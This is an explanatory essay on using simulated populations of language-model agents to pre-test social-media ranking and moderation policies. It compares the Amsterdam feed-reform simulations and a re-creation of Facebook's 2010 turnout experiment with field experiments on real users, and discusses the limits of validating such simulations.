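# Can simulated populations of language-model agents credibly pre-test platform and AI policy?

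## What a simulated population is and what testing a policy on one involves

A simulated population is a set of computer agents that stands in for the users of a service or the public that a rule would affect. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, plays each agent. The model works from a persona (a written profile with details such as age, politics and interests), some memory of what the agent has done, and a list of possible actions such as posting, liking or following. Researchers put hundreds or thousands of these agents on an imitation social network, change a platform policy (any rule a platform sets for its service, including how it ranks posts and punishes violations), and compare what happens.

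The usual case for simulating users is that experiments on real ones can harm them and run into ethical, legal and practical limits, as Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide to language models for researchers. Both academics and companies such as Artificial Societies and Chirper.ai have built simulated platforms. Chopra (2025), in *New Paper at AAMAS 2025*, a post from the MIT Media Lab, presents software that lets policymakers try out interventions before adopting them, and describes a New Zealand research institute using it to plan for bird flu with five million simulated citizens.

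### How platforms measure a policy now

Platforms can already learn what a policy does by running an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to one of two versions of a service and compare what the two groups do. This is one kind of field experiment, a randomised experiment on real people using a real service. It estimates the treatment effect, which is the average difference the policy makes to an outcome compared with leaving things as they were.

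Suppose a platform wants people to stop sharing articles they have not opened, and builds a prompt that appears before each share. It shows the prompt to 10,000 random users and leaves another 10,000 alone. Over the next week, the first group shares 1.6 articles per person and the second 1.9, so the estimated treatment effect is −0.3 shares per person per week, a fall of about 16 per cent. The company compares groups because it cannot observe the same person in the same week both with and without the prompt. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else. The estimate is still uncertain because people differ a great deal in how much they share. If the standard deviation of weekly shares is 3, the margin of error is about ±0.08 with 10,000 users in each group and about ±0.26 with 1,000, so detecting small effects takes very large groups or long tests.

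The calculation assumes that each user's behaviour depends only on the version that user received. This often fails on a social network because one user's posts appear in other users' feeds, a problem statisticians call network interference. Suppose the 20,000 users in the example are the whole network and shared 2.0 articles each before the test. The prompt directly cuts a user's sharing by 0.3. It also cuts it by up to 0.2 more, depending on how many of the user's friends get the prompt, because the user then sees fewer articles to pass on. During the test, about half of each user's friends have the prompt, so both groups lose 0.1 through their friends. The untreated group drops to 1.9 and the treated group to 1.6, so the company measures an effect of −0.3. Launching the prompt to everyone would have cut sharing from 2.0 to 1.5, an effect of −0.5.

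Real gaps can be larger than that. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same change in two parallel experiments on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The change adjusted the ranking of videos and the order of icons in the sharing panel to encourage sharing. When the team randomly assigned individual users, shares rose 7.8 per cent. When they grouped about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters of people who interact with one another and assigned whole clusters to one version or the other, shares rose 26.6 per cent. Even the higher figure may be too low, since only 44.7 per cent of sharing on the platform stayed inside a cluster, and many people in treated clusters were presumably still swapping videos with people on the old version. Interference can also make an estimate too high, as *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment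 Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) notes, and *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) cites evidence that the resulting bias can be as big as the effect itself.

A/B tests are also slow. On day 28 of the Kuaishou test, a gain in seven-day retention was still not distinguishable from zero in a plain comparison of the two groups, and only just distinguishable in a statistically adjusted one. Companies control these tests, so outside researchers and regulators normally cannot run them.

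A simulation avoids several of these limits. The researcher can run the same network twice, once with nobody under the new policy and once with everybody under it, so the measured effect includes spillovers between friends. Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, point out that a real experiment happens only once, so the true effect under interference can't be observed. A researcher can compute that effect in a simulator, but only for the simulated agents.

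### One simulation, step by step

Shirani and Bayati's system, for example, has 20,000 agents and re-creates a Facebook experiment on voter turnout. Bin Tareaf (2026) built TraitMix, the system in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, to study how a society's mix of personalities affects its polarisation. In its standard run, 100 agents argue about topics such as gun control and immigration for 30 rounds.

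Researchers first have to decide who is in the population. Shirani and Bayati took demographic profiles from US Census data and matched them at random to accounts in a real Twitter follower network. Random matching produces odd pairings, such as a very sociable profile on an account with few ties, so a language model then revised each agent's follows, picked two to four interests, and named one to seven close friends. A second model gave each agent a political stance, such as "moderate swing voter" or "conservative-leaning low-turnout". The agents' age, job and education come from records of real people, but their politics and baseline readiness to vote are guesses generated by a language model. Other teams do not aim for a representative sample. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulates a technology forum with plausible-looking personas and does not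 try to match the forum's actual membership.

Writing a persona into a prompt does not guarantee that the model will act on it. Bin Tareaf gave every persona configuration a 120-question personality inventory before the main runs. One model's answers ranked nine configurations almost perfectly on agreeableness, but the most and least agreeable personas differed by only 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and changing the population's personality mix barely affected behaviour. Bin Tareaf excluded this model under a rule added after seeing its results, then applied the rule to every model.

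Next comes the feed. In each round of TraitMix an agent becomes active with probability 0.4, since most users of a real platform are absent at any given moment. An active agent receives up to ten posts, which the program ranks by a score:

score = [1.0 × (1 − opinion gap ÷ 6) + 0.5 × (1 + popularity + freshness)] × follow boost

Opinions run from −3 to +3, so the widest possible gap is 6. For an agent at +2, a post by an author at +2 scores 1 on the first term, and a post by an author at −1 scores 0.5. Popularity grows with likes, freshness fades over the rounds, and the boost applies when the agent already follows the author. A ranking policy is a change to this formula. To test a feed that gives no preference to like-minded authors, the researcher removes the opinion term and runs the simulation again, as Bin Tareaf did in ten conditions. The formula uses the agents' private opinions, which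 no platform can see. Bin Tareaf also ran a variant that uses each author's latest posted stance, which is closer to what a company could build.

The program now assembles a prompt from the persona, the feed and the agent's recent memory, and the model returns one action: post, reply, like, follow, unfollow or pass. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which runs on the OASIS simulation framework, the model instead receives an agent's whole feed in one call and returns all its likes, comments, reposts and follows together. Shirani and Bayati's agents see up to five posts, with counts of the likes and replies from people they follow, and also choose when to log in next.

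A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to store what happened and write it into the next prompt. TraitMix keeps each agent's last ten actions. Shirani and Bayati carry over a short summary of the previous session and the agent's latest stated likelihood of voting. The forum simulation gives its agents the discussion thread instead of individual memories. Each round's follows and unfollows change the network, which changes the next round's feeds.

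Researchers measure outcomes either by counting the agents' actions or by asking the agents questions. Every five rounds, TraitMix privately asks each agent for its position on each topic, so that a quiet agent is not counted as a moderate one. Shirani and Bayati track likelihood of voting on a scale from 0 to 4 and ask each agent a final question on election day.

The last step is to compare the old rule with the new one. Because agents influence one another, a whole run counts as a single observation. The researcher fixes a random seed, a number that determines the random draws behind the starting population, and runs the society under each rule from that seed. The difference between the two outcomes, averaged over several seeds (eight in most of Bin Tareaf's experiments), is the simulated treatment effect. Adding seeds reduces the uncertainty about what this particular simulator does,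 but it doesn't show whether people would do the same.

Fidelity, meaning how closely the simulated population matches real people on a stated measure, matters more for a policy test than size. Chopra reports a simulated New York City of 8.4 million agents, which saves computation by using shared "archetypes" instead of a separate model call for every agent. *ABSClaw* (2026) mentions a system that exceeds a billion agents by mixing full language models with distilled ones, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. But if the agents share a flaw, adding more of them makes the result more stable without making it more accurate.

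### Agent-based models before language models

Researchers simulated societies long before they had language models. In an agent-based model, many simple agents follow a few rules, and large-scale patterns arise from their interactions. In Thomas Schelling's classic 1971 model of segregation, households of two groups move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The method spread in the 1990s as computers became cheap, gained its own journal and association, and stalled after 2010.

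Larooij and Törnberg (2025), who have themselves simulated reforms to social media feeds, review both this history and the newer work in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. They write that the older models drew two main complaints. Agents that follow if-then rules represent people poorly, and modellers often made up those rules from intuition, without clearly linking them to data or existing theory. A model with enough adjustable settings can also be made to fit nearly anything. Some models gave different results after small changes to their starting conditions, others could not be replicated, and a few published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. Once platforms and phones were producing abundant records of real behaviour, journals began asking modellers to check their work against those records, and many could not do so.

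Schelling's model reproduces the pattern of segregation but could still badly mispredict the effect of a reform. Critics objected that it explains segregation by mutual dislike and leaves out structural racism, white flight and redlining (the refusal of mortgages in Black neighbourhoods). Someone who accepted the model's explanation would conclude that ending discriminatory lending would change nothing.

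Language models seemed to answer the complaint about unrealistic agents. In 2023 Park and colleagues published *Generative Agents*, in which agents in a virtual town remembered, planned and talked to one another, and the field then grew quickly. By the end of March 2026, a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" returned 4,200 results for that year alone, according to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026). The complaint about grounding in data is harder to answer.

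### Plausible, familiar, or predictive

Strictly speaking, validation means checking a simulation's output against human data that its builders did not use, but researchers apply the word to three quite different achievements.

The weakest kind of success is plausibility, which means the output looks right. Human raters read simulated conversations and judge whether people could have written them, or try to tell them from real ones. For the sharing prompt above, the agents' posts would have to pass for human. A stronger kind is reproducing a known pattern, such as agents forming echo chambers or a few accounts collecting most of the followers, as on real networks. The strongest is predicting the effect of a change. If the simulated prompt cuts sharing by 0.5 per person, a test on people should find a cut close to 0.5. A simulator can do well on the first two and still get the direction of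 the effect wrong.

In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue that anyone who uses a simulation to ask what a new rule would do is claiming that the simulation's working parts correspond to the real causes. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales multiply numbers correctly, although most people do not multiply that way. If a simulated network becomes polarised, the cause could be the feed algorithm, the shape of the network, or the wording of the prompts. If it is the prompts, a test of a new algorithm is uninformative. Zhao and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of treating evidence that a single agent behaves sensibly (it remembers facts, say) as support for claims about the whole society.

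Zhao and colleagues concede that for situations people have already tested, a simulator may only need to match the observed outcomes, whether or not it reproduces their causes. If a simulator had correctly predicted the effects of dozens of past ranking changes, we would have decent grounds to trust it on another of the same sort. Those grounds are weaker for a policy unlike any in the record, which is the kind that platforms and regulators most want to preview. Pattern-oriented modelling, which *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes as one of the field's historical safeguards, is a partial remedy. It requires a model to match several independent patterns at once, which fewer wrong models can do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a newer two-stage protocol, in which the simulator must replicate established experimental findings before anyone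 uses it for new predictions.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers check these simulations. They searched Scopus on 27 March 2025, followed up references, and kept 35 papers in which language-model agents interact with one another and the aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. As a main method, 14 papers compared results with well-known social patterns, 12 relied on judgements by people or a language model, and 12 used human data (a paper could count more than once). Subjective checks were the main method in 22 papers and the only method in 15. About half of the papers included some external, objective check, a higher share than for the older models. Most papers reported a single run.

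The objective checks often measured the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg apply a standard called operational validity, which requires a model to be accurate enough for its stated purpose, within the range of situations it is meant for. Showing that simulated posts read like real ones does little to validate a simulation built to study ranking algorithms. It should match how people share, or how they respond to what they see. Much of the human data in the review came from platforms operating under their existing rules. Such data can show that agents behave like users under those rules, but not what users would do under different ones.

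The review is limited because one person did the coding, many of the papers were preprints, and the search closed in March 2025. More recent work does not suggest that the field has caught up. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* still describes the validation gap as heavily under-addressed relative to the number of papers appearing.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make validation harder, for three reasons. First, the models are opaque, so nobody can explain why a given prompt produced a given action, and the same prompt can produce a different action next time. Second, the models can misrepresent people. They tend to write longer and more polite text than people do and to exaggerate group stereotypes, and because their training data includes scientific papers, an apparent discovery may only repeat a published finding. Third, their output becomes erratic in situations far from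 the training data, such as under a policy that no platform has tried.

Barolo notes that simulated arguments tend to drift towards consensus, and attributes this mainly to the training that makes models helpful assistants. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites a review in which most studies that measured variance found less among agents than among people. On a platform where a small minority commits the worst abuse, a simulation with too little variety could miss the behaviour a moderation rule targets.

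### Screening use and decisive use

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how people use the result. In screening use, a simulation helps to decide which designs to test on people. In decisive use, it replaces that test and serves as grounds for the decision. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction for behavioural science. It calls the first approach "simulate-then-validate" and the second "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers check the model in one setting and then trust it in a related one without new human data.

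A platform with forty versions of the sharing prompt and time to A/B test only four could simulate all forty and test the four that do best. If the simulation is wrong about one of them, the company wastes a test slot, whereas launching on the simulation alone would expose every user to the mistake.

Screening still needs a simulator that can tell good designs from bad ones, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hullman and colleagues cite a large replication study of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. These are the highest rates across several models and may not come from the same one. But a simulator with both rates would flag real and non-existent effects about equally often, so a positive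 result would be almost no evidence that a design works. Low variance probably contributes to the false positives, because small differences between groups look significant when agents are too similar. In another review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one of 53 studies tested the models on new scenarios and compared the results with human predictions.

Screening errors can also go unnoticed. A company will find out if one of the four designs it tests fails, but not if one of the thirty-six it dropped was good. For example, if agents drift to agreement on their own, a prompt meant to calm arguments will have little effect and tend to rank low.

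Decisive use requires much more. Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work in econometrics, set out two conditions for replacing human responses with model responses. The model must not have seen the scenarios in training, and its errors must not distort the quantity under study. A model can be accurate on average and still fail the second condition. In the sharing prompt example, real sharing would fall from 2.0 to 1.5. If the agents share 1.8 without the prompt and 1.7 with it, their errors of −0.2 and +0.2 average to zero, but the simulated effect is −0.1 and the real one is −0.5. Hullman and colleagues report a statistical demonstration in which labels from a model with 90 per cent accuracy biased a downstream estimate by roughly 30 per cent. A researcher who could verify that such errors were absent would already have the human data and would not need the simulation. One way to reduce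 this problem is calibration, which corrects simulated outcomes with a formula fitted on human data, though it still requires collecting some of that data.

The two uses can be hard to separate in practice. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that people may read simulators as causal or policy-relevant models when researchers have checked them only as generators of plausible text. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) asks authors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, which would at least let a regulator see when someone had applied the conclusions beyond those conditions. One simulation can also serve both uses. If a company simulates a risky moderation rule, sees no harm among the agents, and then tests the rule on real users, the simulation is a screening step for whether the rule works but the only evidence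 on whether it is safe to try on people.

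## Feed ranking: simulated reforms of social media

Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam and Duke University used a simulated population to screen news feed designs in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023). They asked whether a platform could bring political opponents into contact without making their exchanges more abusive. They wanted a range of possible outcomes to guide later research, not a forecast of events on a real service.

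### Three feeds on one simulated day

Each of the 500 agents was based on a self-reported Twitter user in the 2020 American National Election Study, a large US survey of political attitudes. Its persona listed details such as the respondent's age, income, religion, voting record and party, and a language model invented a name, hobbies and personality traits. If a respondent never discussed politics online, the persona left politics out. Each agent followed 30 others, with a bias towards those with similar politics, and this network stayed fixed. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

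The simulation covered roughly one day. Some agents received 15 news stories from 1 July 2020, and each shared the one that would most interest its persona, with a comment. The program then activated agents one at a time, heavy users more often, and showed each a feed of these posts to like or comment on. The first feed ranked posts from followed accounts by likes and comments. The second applied the same ranking to posts from all agents. The third was a "bridging" feed, which ranked each post by its likes from members of the party opposed to its author's.

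Google's Perspective API, an automatic scorer of comments, rated the toxicity of the conversation. The E–I index measured contact across party lines. If E is the number of interactions between members of different parties (external) and I the number within a party (internal), the index is

(E − I) ÷ (E + I)

and runs from −1, when people deal only with their own side, to +1. If 11 of 200 comments cross party lines, it is (11 − 189) ÷ 200 = −0.89, which is the value for the first feed.

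| Feed | Toxicity | E–I index, comments | E–I index, likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, most engaging first | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.97 |
| All accounts, most engaging first | 0.13 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
| Bridging | 0.07 | +0.33 | −0.18 |

Under the bridging feed, about two-thirds of comments crossed party lines, and the conversation was less toxic than under the other two feeds. Under the second feed, agents replied to posts that upset them, and those replies moved the posts higher in the next agent's feed.

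The bridging result follows partly from the rule itself, since a feed that puts posts liked by the poster's political opponents at the top will collect more cross-party likes even if nobody's habits change. The fall in toxicity is more interesting, but it comes from a single simulated day and an automatic score. Törnberg and colleagues planned to add human raters later. They also acknowledged the models' bias towards politeness, although the second feed was about as toxic as American Twitter.

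### A platform that grows its own network

In the next Amsterdam simulation, *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), agents build the follower network during the run. The 500 personas again come from the election study. At each step the program picks an agent at random, who may write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something or follow someone. A run lasts 10,000 steps, or about 20 turns per agent. The timeline shows ten posts: five from accounts the agent follows and five from strangers, which the program selects by how often others have reposted them. GPT-4o-mini played the agents in five runs, and two other models gave the same broad patterns on the unreformed platform.

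Larooij and Törnberg looked for three familiar problems. The first was partisan separation, which they measured by applying the E–I index to follows. The index averaged −0.84, so only about 8 in 100 follows crossed party lines.

The second was unequal attention, which they measured with the Gini coefficient, as economists do for income. The coefficient is the average gap in followers across all pairs of accounts, counting each account's zero gap with itself, divided by twice the mean number of followers. Five accounts with two followers each score 0. Accounts with 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 followers score 0.4, and the score approaches 1 as one account among many has all the followers. The simulated platform scored 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of all reposts. Some of the inequality in reposts would arise by chance. Posts received only 1.1 reposts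 on average, so if reposts had landed at random, many posts would still have had none and the Gini would have been about 0.5. The same calculation for followers, at 6.9 per agent, gives about 0.2. The simulated values are far above both, so chance alone doesn't explain the inequality.

The third problem was the influence of extreme users, measured as the correlation between an agent's partisanship and the number of followers or reposts it gained. The correlation was 0.11 for followers and 0.09 for reposts, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in followers. In one of the five runs, the correlation for followers was 0.01. This is weak evidence that the simulated platform had the problem at all.

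They then tried six reforms, again averaging five runs of each.

| Reform | Followers of the most-followed agent | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | E–I index −0.84; Gini 0.83 for followers, 0.94 for reposts |
| Chronological: strangers' posts appear newest first | 56 | Gini 0.51 for followers, 0.73 for reposts; no fall in partisan separation; stronger link between extremity and influence |
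| Downplay dominant: strangers' posts with few reposts come first | 132 | Smaller fall in inequality; no measurable change in separation or in the influence of extreme users |
| Boost opponents: posts from the other party come first | 188 | Little change on any measure |
| Bridging attributes: posts that score high on empathy and reasoning come first | 168 | E–I index −0.74; much weaker link between extremity and influence; slightly more inequality |
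| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Little change in the network, but more following and reposting |
| Hide biographies when agents decide whom to follow | 192 | Little change |

The chronological feed cut inequality most because a popular post no longer earned extra visibility. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that this feed strengthened extreme users' position because their posts stand out more when nothing is filtered, but they did not test this. Bridging raised the share of follows that cross party lines from about 8% to 13%. One of the five unreformed runs also came out at −0.74, so a single run could reach that value by chance, but chance is less likely to explain a gap between two five-run averages.

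### The same reforms on real users

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* notes that Larooij and Törnberg checked their platform against known social patterns. They compared none of the six effects with a human experiment, although experiments on real users have tested changes similar to three of the simulated ones: chronological order, more content from the other side, and bridging.

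The largest test of chronological feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched some consenting users to a newest-first feed and left the others on the default. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research but could not censor the findings. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook less uncivil content. Their affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party compared with warmth towards one's own) did not change detectably over three months.

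Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, without the company's involvement. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events. They were also more likely to follow at least one conservative account (11.7 per cent against 8.0). People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in their opinions or the accounts they followed. Neither switch affected affective polarisation.

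Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to people continuing to follow the accounts that the algorithm led them to, so they still see those accounts after they turn it off. The simulated agents, by contrast, build their network from scratch under whichever feed the researchers choose. The chronological result therefore describes a platform that never ranked strangers' posts by popularity. If a regulator ordered an existing platform to change its feed, its users would already have their follow lists, so the X experiment is the better guide to that case.

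The simulation's result on the concentration of attention has some indirect support. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which people see only accounts they have retweeted before. It estimates that engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly over those accounts, which is consistent with the drop in the simulated Gini. But this estimate also comes from a model, and the chronological feed raised engagement in about a third of the months covered.

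The simulated chronological feed did not reduce partisan separation. The Meta data may be consistent with this. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a researcher's commentary, cites a result in the supplement to Guess and colleagues' paper that the ranked feed showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did.

The evidence on whether feed ranking amplifies extreme voices conflicts. In the simulation, dropping the ranking helped partisan agents gain followers. On X, the ranking favoured activists: their posts were about 27 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* also found that tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm left readers feeling worse about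 the other party than tweets from a chronological feed did. The simulation did not measure any of these quantities. Its strongly partisan agents are not equivalent to activist accounts, and X's algorithm does much more than count reposts. Still, the X data give little support for concluding from the simulation that a chronological feed amplifies extremists.

The simulated boost to posts from the other party had almost no effect, and a real experiment with a similar aim also found none, though it measured different outcomes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut 23,377 users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. Those users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed. This agreement is weak evidence that the simulated agents respond as people do, because a simulator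 whose agents ignored their feeds entirely would also have predicted no effect.

Of the simulated reforms, bridging has the closest match in a field experiment. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. One of their five rankings put posts with high scores on the bridging attributes of Perspective first, the same tool Larooij and Törnberg used for their bridging reform. This ranking did not reduce affective polarisation by a statistically significant amount. A second version, which also pushed down insults, moral outrage and similar content, reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations. Pooled across all five rankings, the reduction was 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale pollsters use to measure how much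 more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one.

One of the five feeds replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged valuable to both the average Republican and the average Democrat. It loosely resembles the 2023 bridging feed, which ranked posts by approval from the author's opponents. The estimated effect on the 1,433 people who received the replacement posts was a reduction in polarisation, but it was not statistically significant.

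*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested a reform that the Amsterdam simulations left out. The researchers used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitude. For a week, they moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more to others'. Among 1,256 participants, less exposure raised warmth towards the other party by 2.11 degrees out of 100 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and more exposure lowered it by 2.48. Reposts, likes and time on the site did not change significantly.

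The two reranking experiments that clearly affected hostility between the parties thus both include a step that moves hostile posts down the feed. Screening can only compare the designs it includes, so a company that had used the 2025 simulation to choose designs for testing would have missed this approach, which was not among the six it simulated.

Neither Amsterdam simulation predicts affective polarisation, the main outcome in most of the field experiments, because the agents never reported how they felt about the other party. The simulations instead measure what happens to a whole network when everyone's feed changes at once. The experiments could not observe this because each was run on a sample of users, so they provide no results to check the simulated E–I index and Gini against.

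### Mechanisms and upper bounds

Larooij and Törnberg defend their simulation first as a minimal model, not a realistic copy of a platform, arguing that if a stripped-down platform still produces the familiar problems, its few remaining features are enough to cause them. They single out a feedback loop in which agents repost what provokes them, the reposts introduce the original posters to new readers, and some of those readers become followers, who then see and repost more. On this account, the problems come from the architecture of social media, and small changes to the algorithm will not fix them.

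In their simulation, the program fills half of every timeline with strangers' posts that have attracted many reposts. This does not fit their statement that the problems arose "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". When they removed this ranking, the most-followed agent had 56 followers instead of 203, which suggests that the algorithm is a major cause of unequal attention.

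The claim holds up better for partisan separation, which persisted under all six reforms. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the separation to reposting and following, but it could instead come from how a language model plays a Democrat or a Republican. Hiding biographies changed little, so agents were not simply reading party labels off profiles. However, they still read posts that a model wrote in character as a partisan. Separating the two causes would take further runs with different personas and prompts, and Larooij and Törnberg say that several hours of computing per run limited how many settings they could explore. Bin Tareaf, whose feed favours like-minded authors, tested for a related risk by varying the feed's size and the weights in its formula to see whether those choices had produced the echo chambers.

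Their other defence is that they made the reforms more extreme than any company would accept, so the simulated effects are upper bounds on the real ones. If that were right, a platform could safely screen out any reform that did little even in its extreme form. But the effects are upper bounds only if the agents respond at least as strongly as people and the simulated reform reaches at least as much of the feed as a real one would, and neither condition is assured.

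The four reforms that alter ranking apply to only five of the ten posts, those from strangers. Piccardi and colleagues reordered posts from any source, as did Stray and colleagues in their bridging rankings. Real reforms can therefore go further than these simulated ones, which are supposed to be extreme.

The model also leaves out effects that could make a real reform stronger. Stray and colleagues expect larger reductions in polarisation if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, partly because politicians, journalists and other prominent users would start writing posts that rank well in the new feed. Törnberg and colleagues said their 2023 agents could not adapt in this way, and the 2025 agents, which write about randomly chosen headlines, have no evident way to do so either.

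The agents in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation cannot leave the platform. Each of the 10,000 steps picks an agent to act, however dull its feed has become, so the program fixes the total amount of activity. The split between posting and reposting barely changed under the chronological feed (54 per cent reposts, against 53 on the base platform). Real Facebook and Instagram users spent much less time on those platforms when they were switched to a chronological feed. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that they did not model the user's experience and that this leaves open whether a healthier platform could keep its users.

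If chronological order drives away casual users first, the remaining users will be more political, which could shift two of the measured outcomes, the E–I index and the influence of partisans. The model cannot capture this effect because its users never leave. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* has agents join and leave its forum every day at rates fitted to real records. That is more realistic, but the rates are set in advance, so they would not change if a new policy annoyed people.

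Time on the platform would not be an adequate measure of satisfaction by itself. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. Across all three platforms, people reported slightly worse experiences, mostly those who received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. A simulator would need to predict both time and satisfaction accurately to help a company that cares about keeping its users, or a regulator that cares about their welfare.

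### Do agents change their minds as people do?

The Amsterdam simulations tracked what agents did but kept the opinions in their personas fixed. To predict polarisation, a simulator would need agents that change their minds about as readily as people do.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested this by rerunning a human experiment with agents. In the original experiment, people rated from 0 to 4 how much they believed a statement about a political topic, saw several other people's ratings, could revise their own, and then chose whom to follow. Proma and colleagues created an agent for each of 341 participants, with the same demographic details and personality scores, and showed it exactly what that participant had seen. They repeated this with twelve models, over three rounds per participant.

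For 10 of the 12 models, the distribution of the agents' initial ratings differed significantly from the human one, and even the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with those of its human counterparts. Models that reason step by step before answering tended to disagree with the statements more than people did. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised them as false. A persona is of little use if the model rates statements by whether they are true instead of by what that person would believe.

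The agents also changed their ratings more than people did and conformed more. Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between the gap separating a participant's rating from the average rating they saw and how far the participant then moved. A person who always moved towards the group in proportion to the gap would score 1. People scored about 0.32. Eleven of the 12 models scored higher, eight of them significantly, and the six models without step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.47.

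If the same tendency holds on a simulated platform, tests of feed ranking will overestimate the benefit of reform. Agents who see more from the other side will move towards it further than people would, so a bridging feed or a boost to opposing posts will look better at reducing polarisation than it is. Agents who see mostly their own side will drift towards it too readily, so the existing feed will look more harmful than it is. Real users seem harder to move, since cutting like-minded content on Facebook by a third changed none of the attitudes measured.

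Agents matched human behaviour more closely when choosing whom to follow. The people they chose held opinions similar to those of the people participants chose. But seven of the nine models that completed this stage picked accounts further from their own opinions than participants did. This weaker preference for like-minded accounts seems at odds with the Amsterdam platform, where 92% of follows stayed within a party. Proma and colleagues' agents saw ratings of a single statement, whereas the Amsterdam agents saw profiles and political posts, so how far simulated users segregate may depend a good deal on what researchers show them.

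Proma and colleagues used only open models, with short personas and no memory between rounds, so richer personas or the strongest commercial models might do better. Among the models they tested, larger ones were not consistently closer to people.

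## Voter turnout: rerunning Facebook's 61-million-user experiment

Unlike the Amsterdam researchers, Shirani and Bayati could check their simulation against the human experiment it re-creates, which Facebook ran on its American users on election day in 2010. That experiment used public records to measure whether people voted, and it found a small effect. Comparing the two results therefore shows directly how far a simulated effect can differ from a real one, but the original is so well known that any agreement between them is hard to interpret.

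### The original experiment

On 2 November 2010, Facebook randomly assigned every adult American who opened the site to one of three groups (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). About 60 million people saw a "social message" at the top of their news feed. It encouraged them to vote and included a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and profile pictures of up to six friends who had. About 611,000 people saw an "informational message", the same message without the friends' pictures. Another 613,000 saw no message.

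The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voter records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher in the social group than in the group with no message. The standard error was 0.17, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.72. The interval is wide despite the experiment's size because Facebook put only about 1 per cent of users in each of the two smaller groups. The informational message had an estimated effect of 0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.28.

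In the social group, which saw friends' pictures, 20.04 per cent reported voting by clicking "I Voted", against 17.96 per cent in the informational group. This difference of 2.08 points is about five times the pictures' effect on verified voting.

A person's chance of voting also rose by about 0.22 points for each close friend who received the social message, while ordinary Facebook friends had no detectable influence. Summed over each user's close friends, this indirect effect was about 1.8 points. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends.

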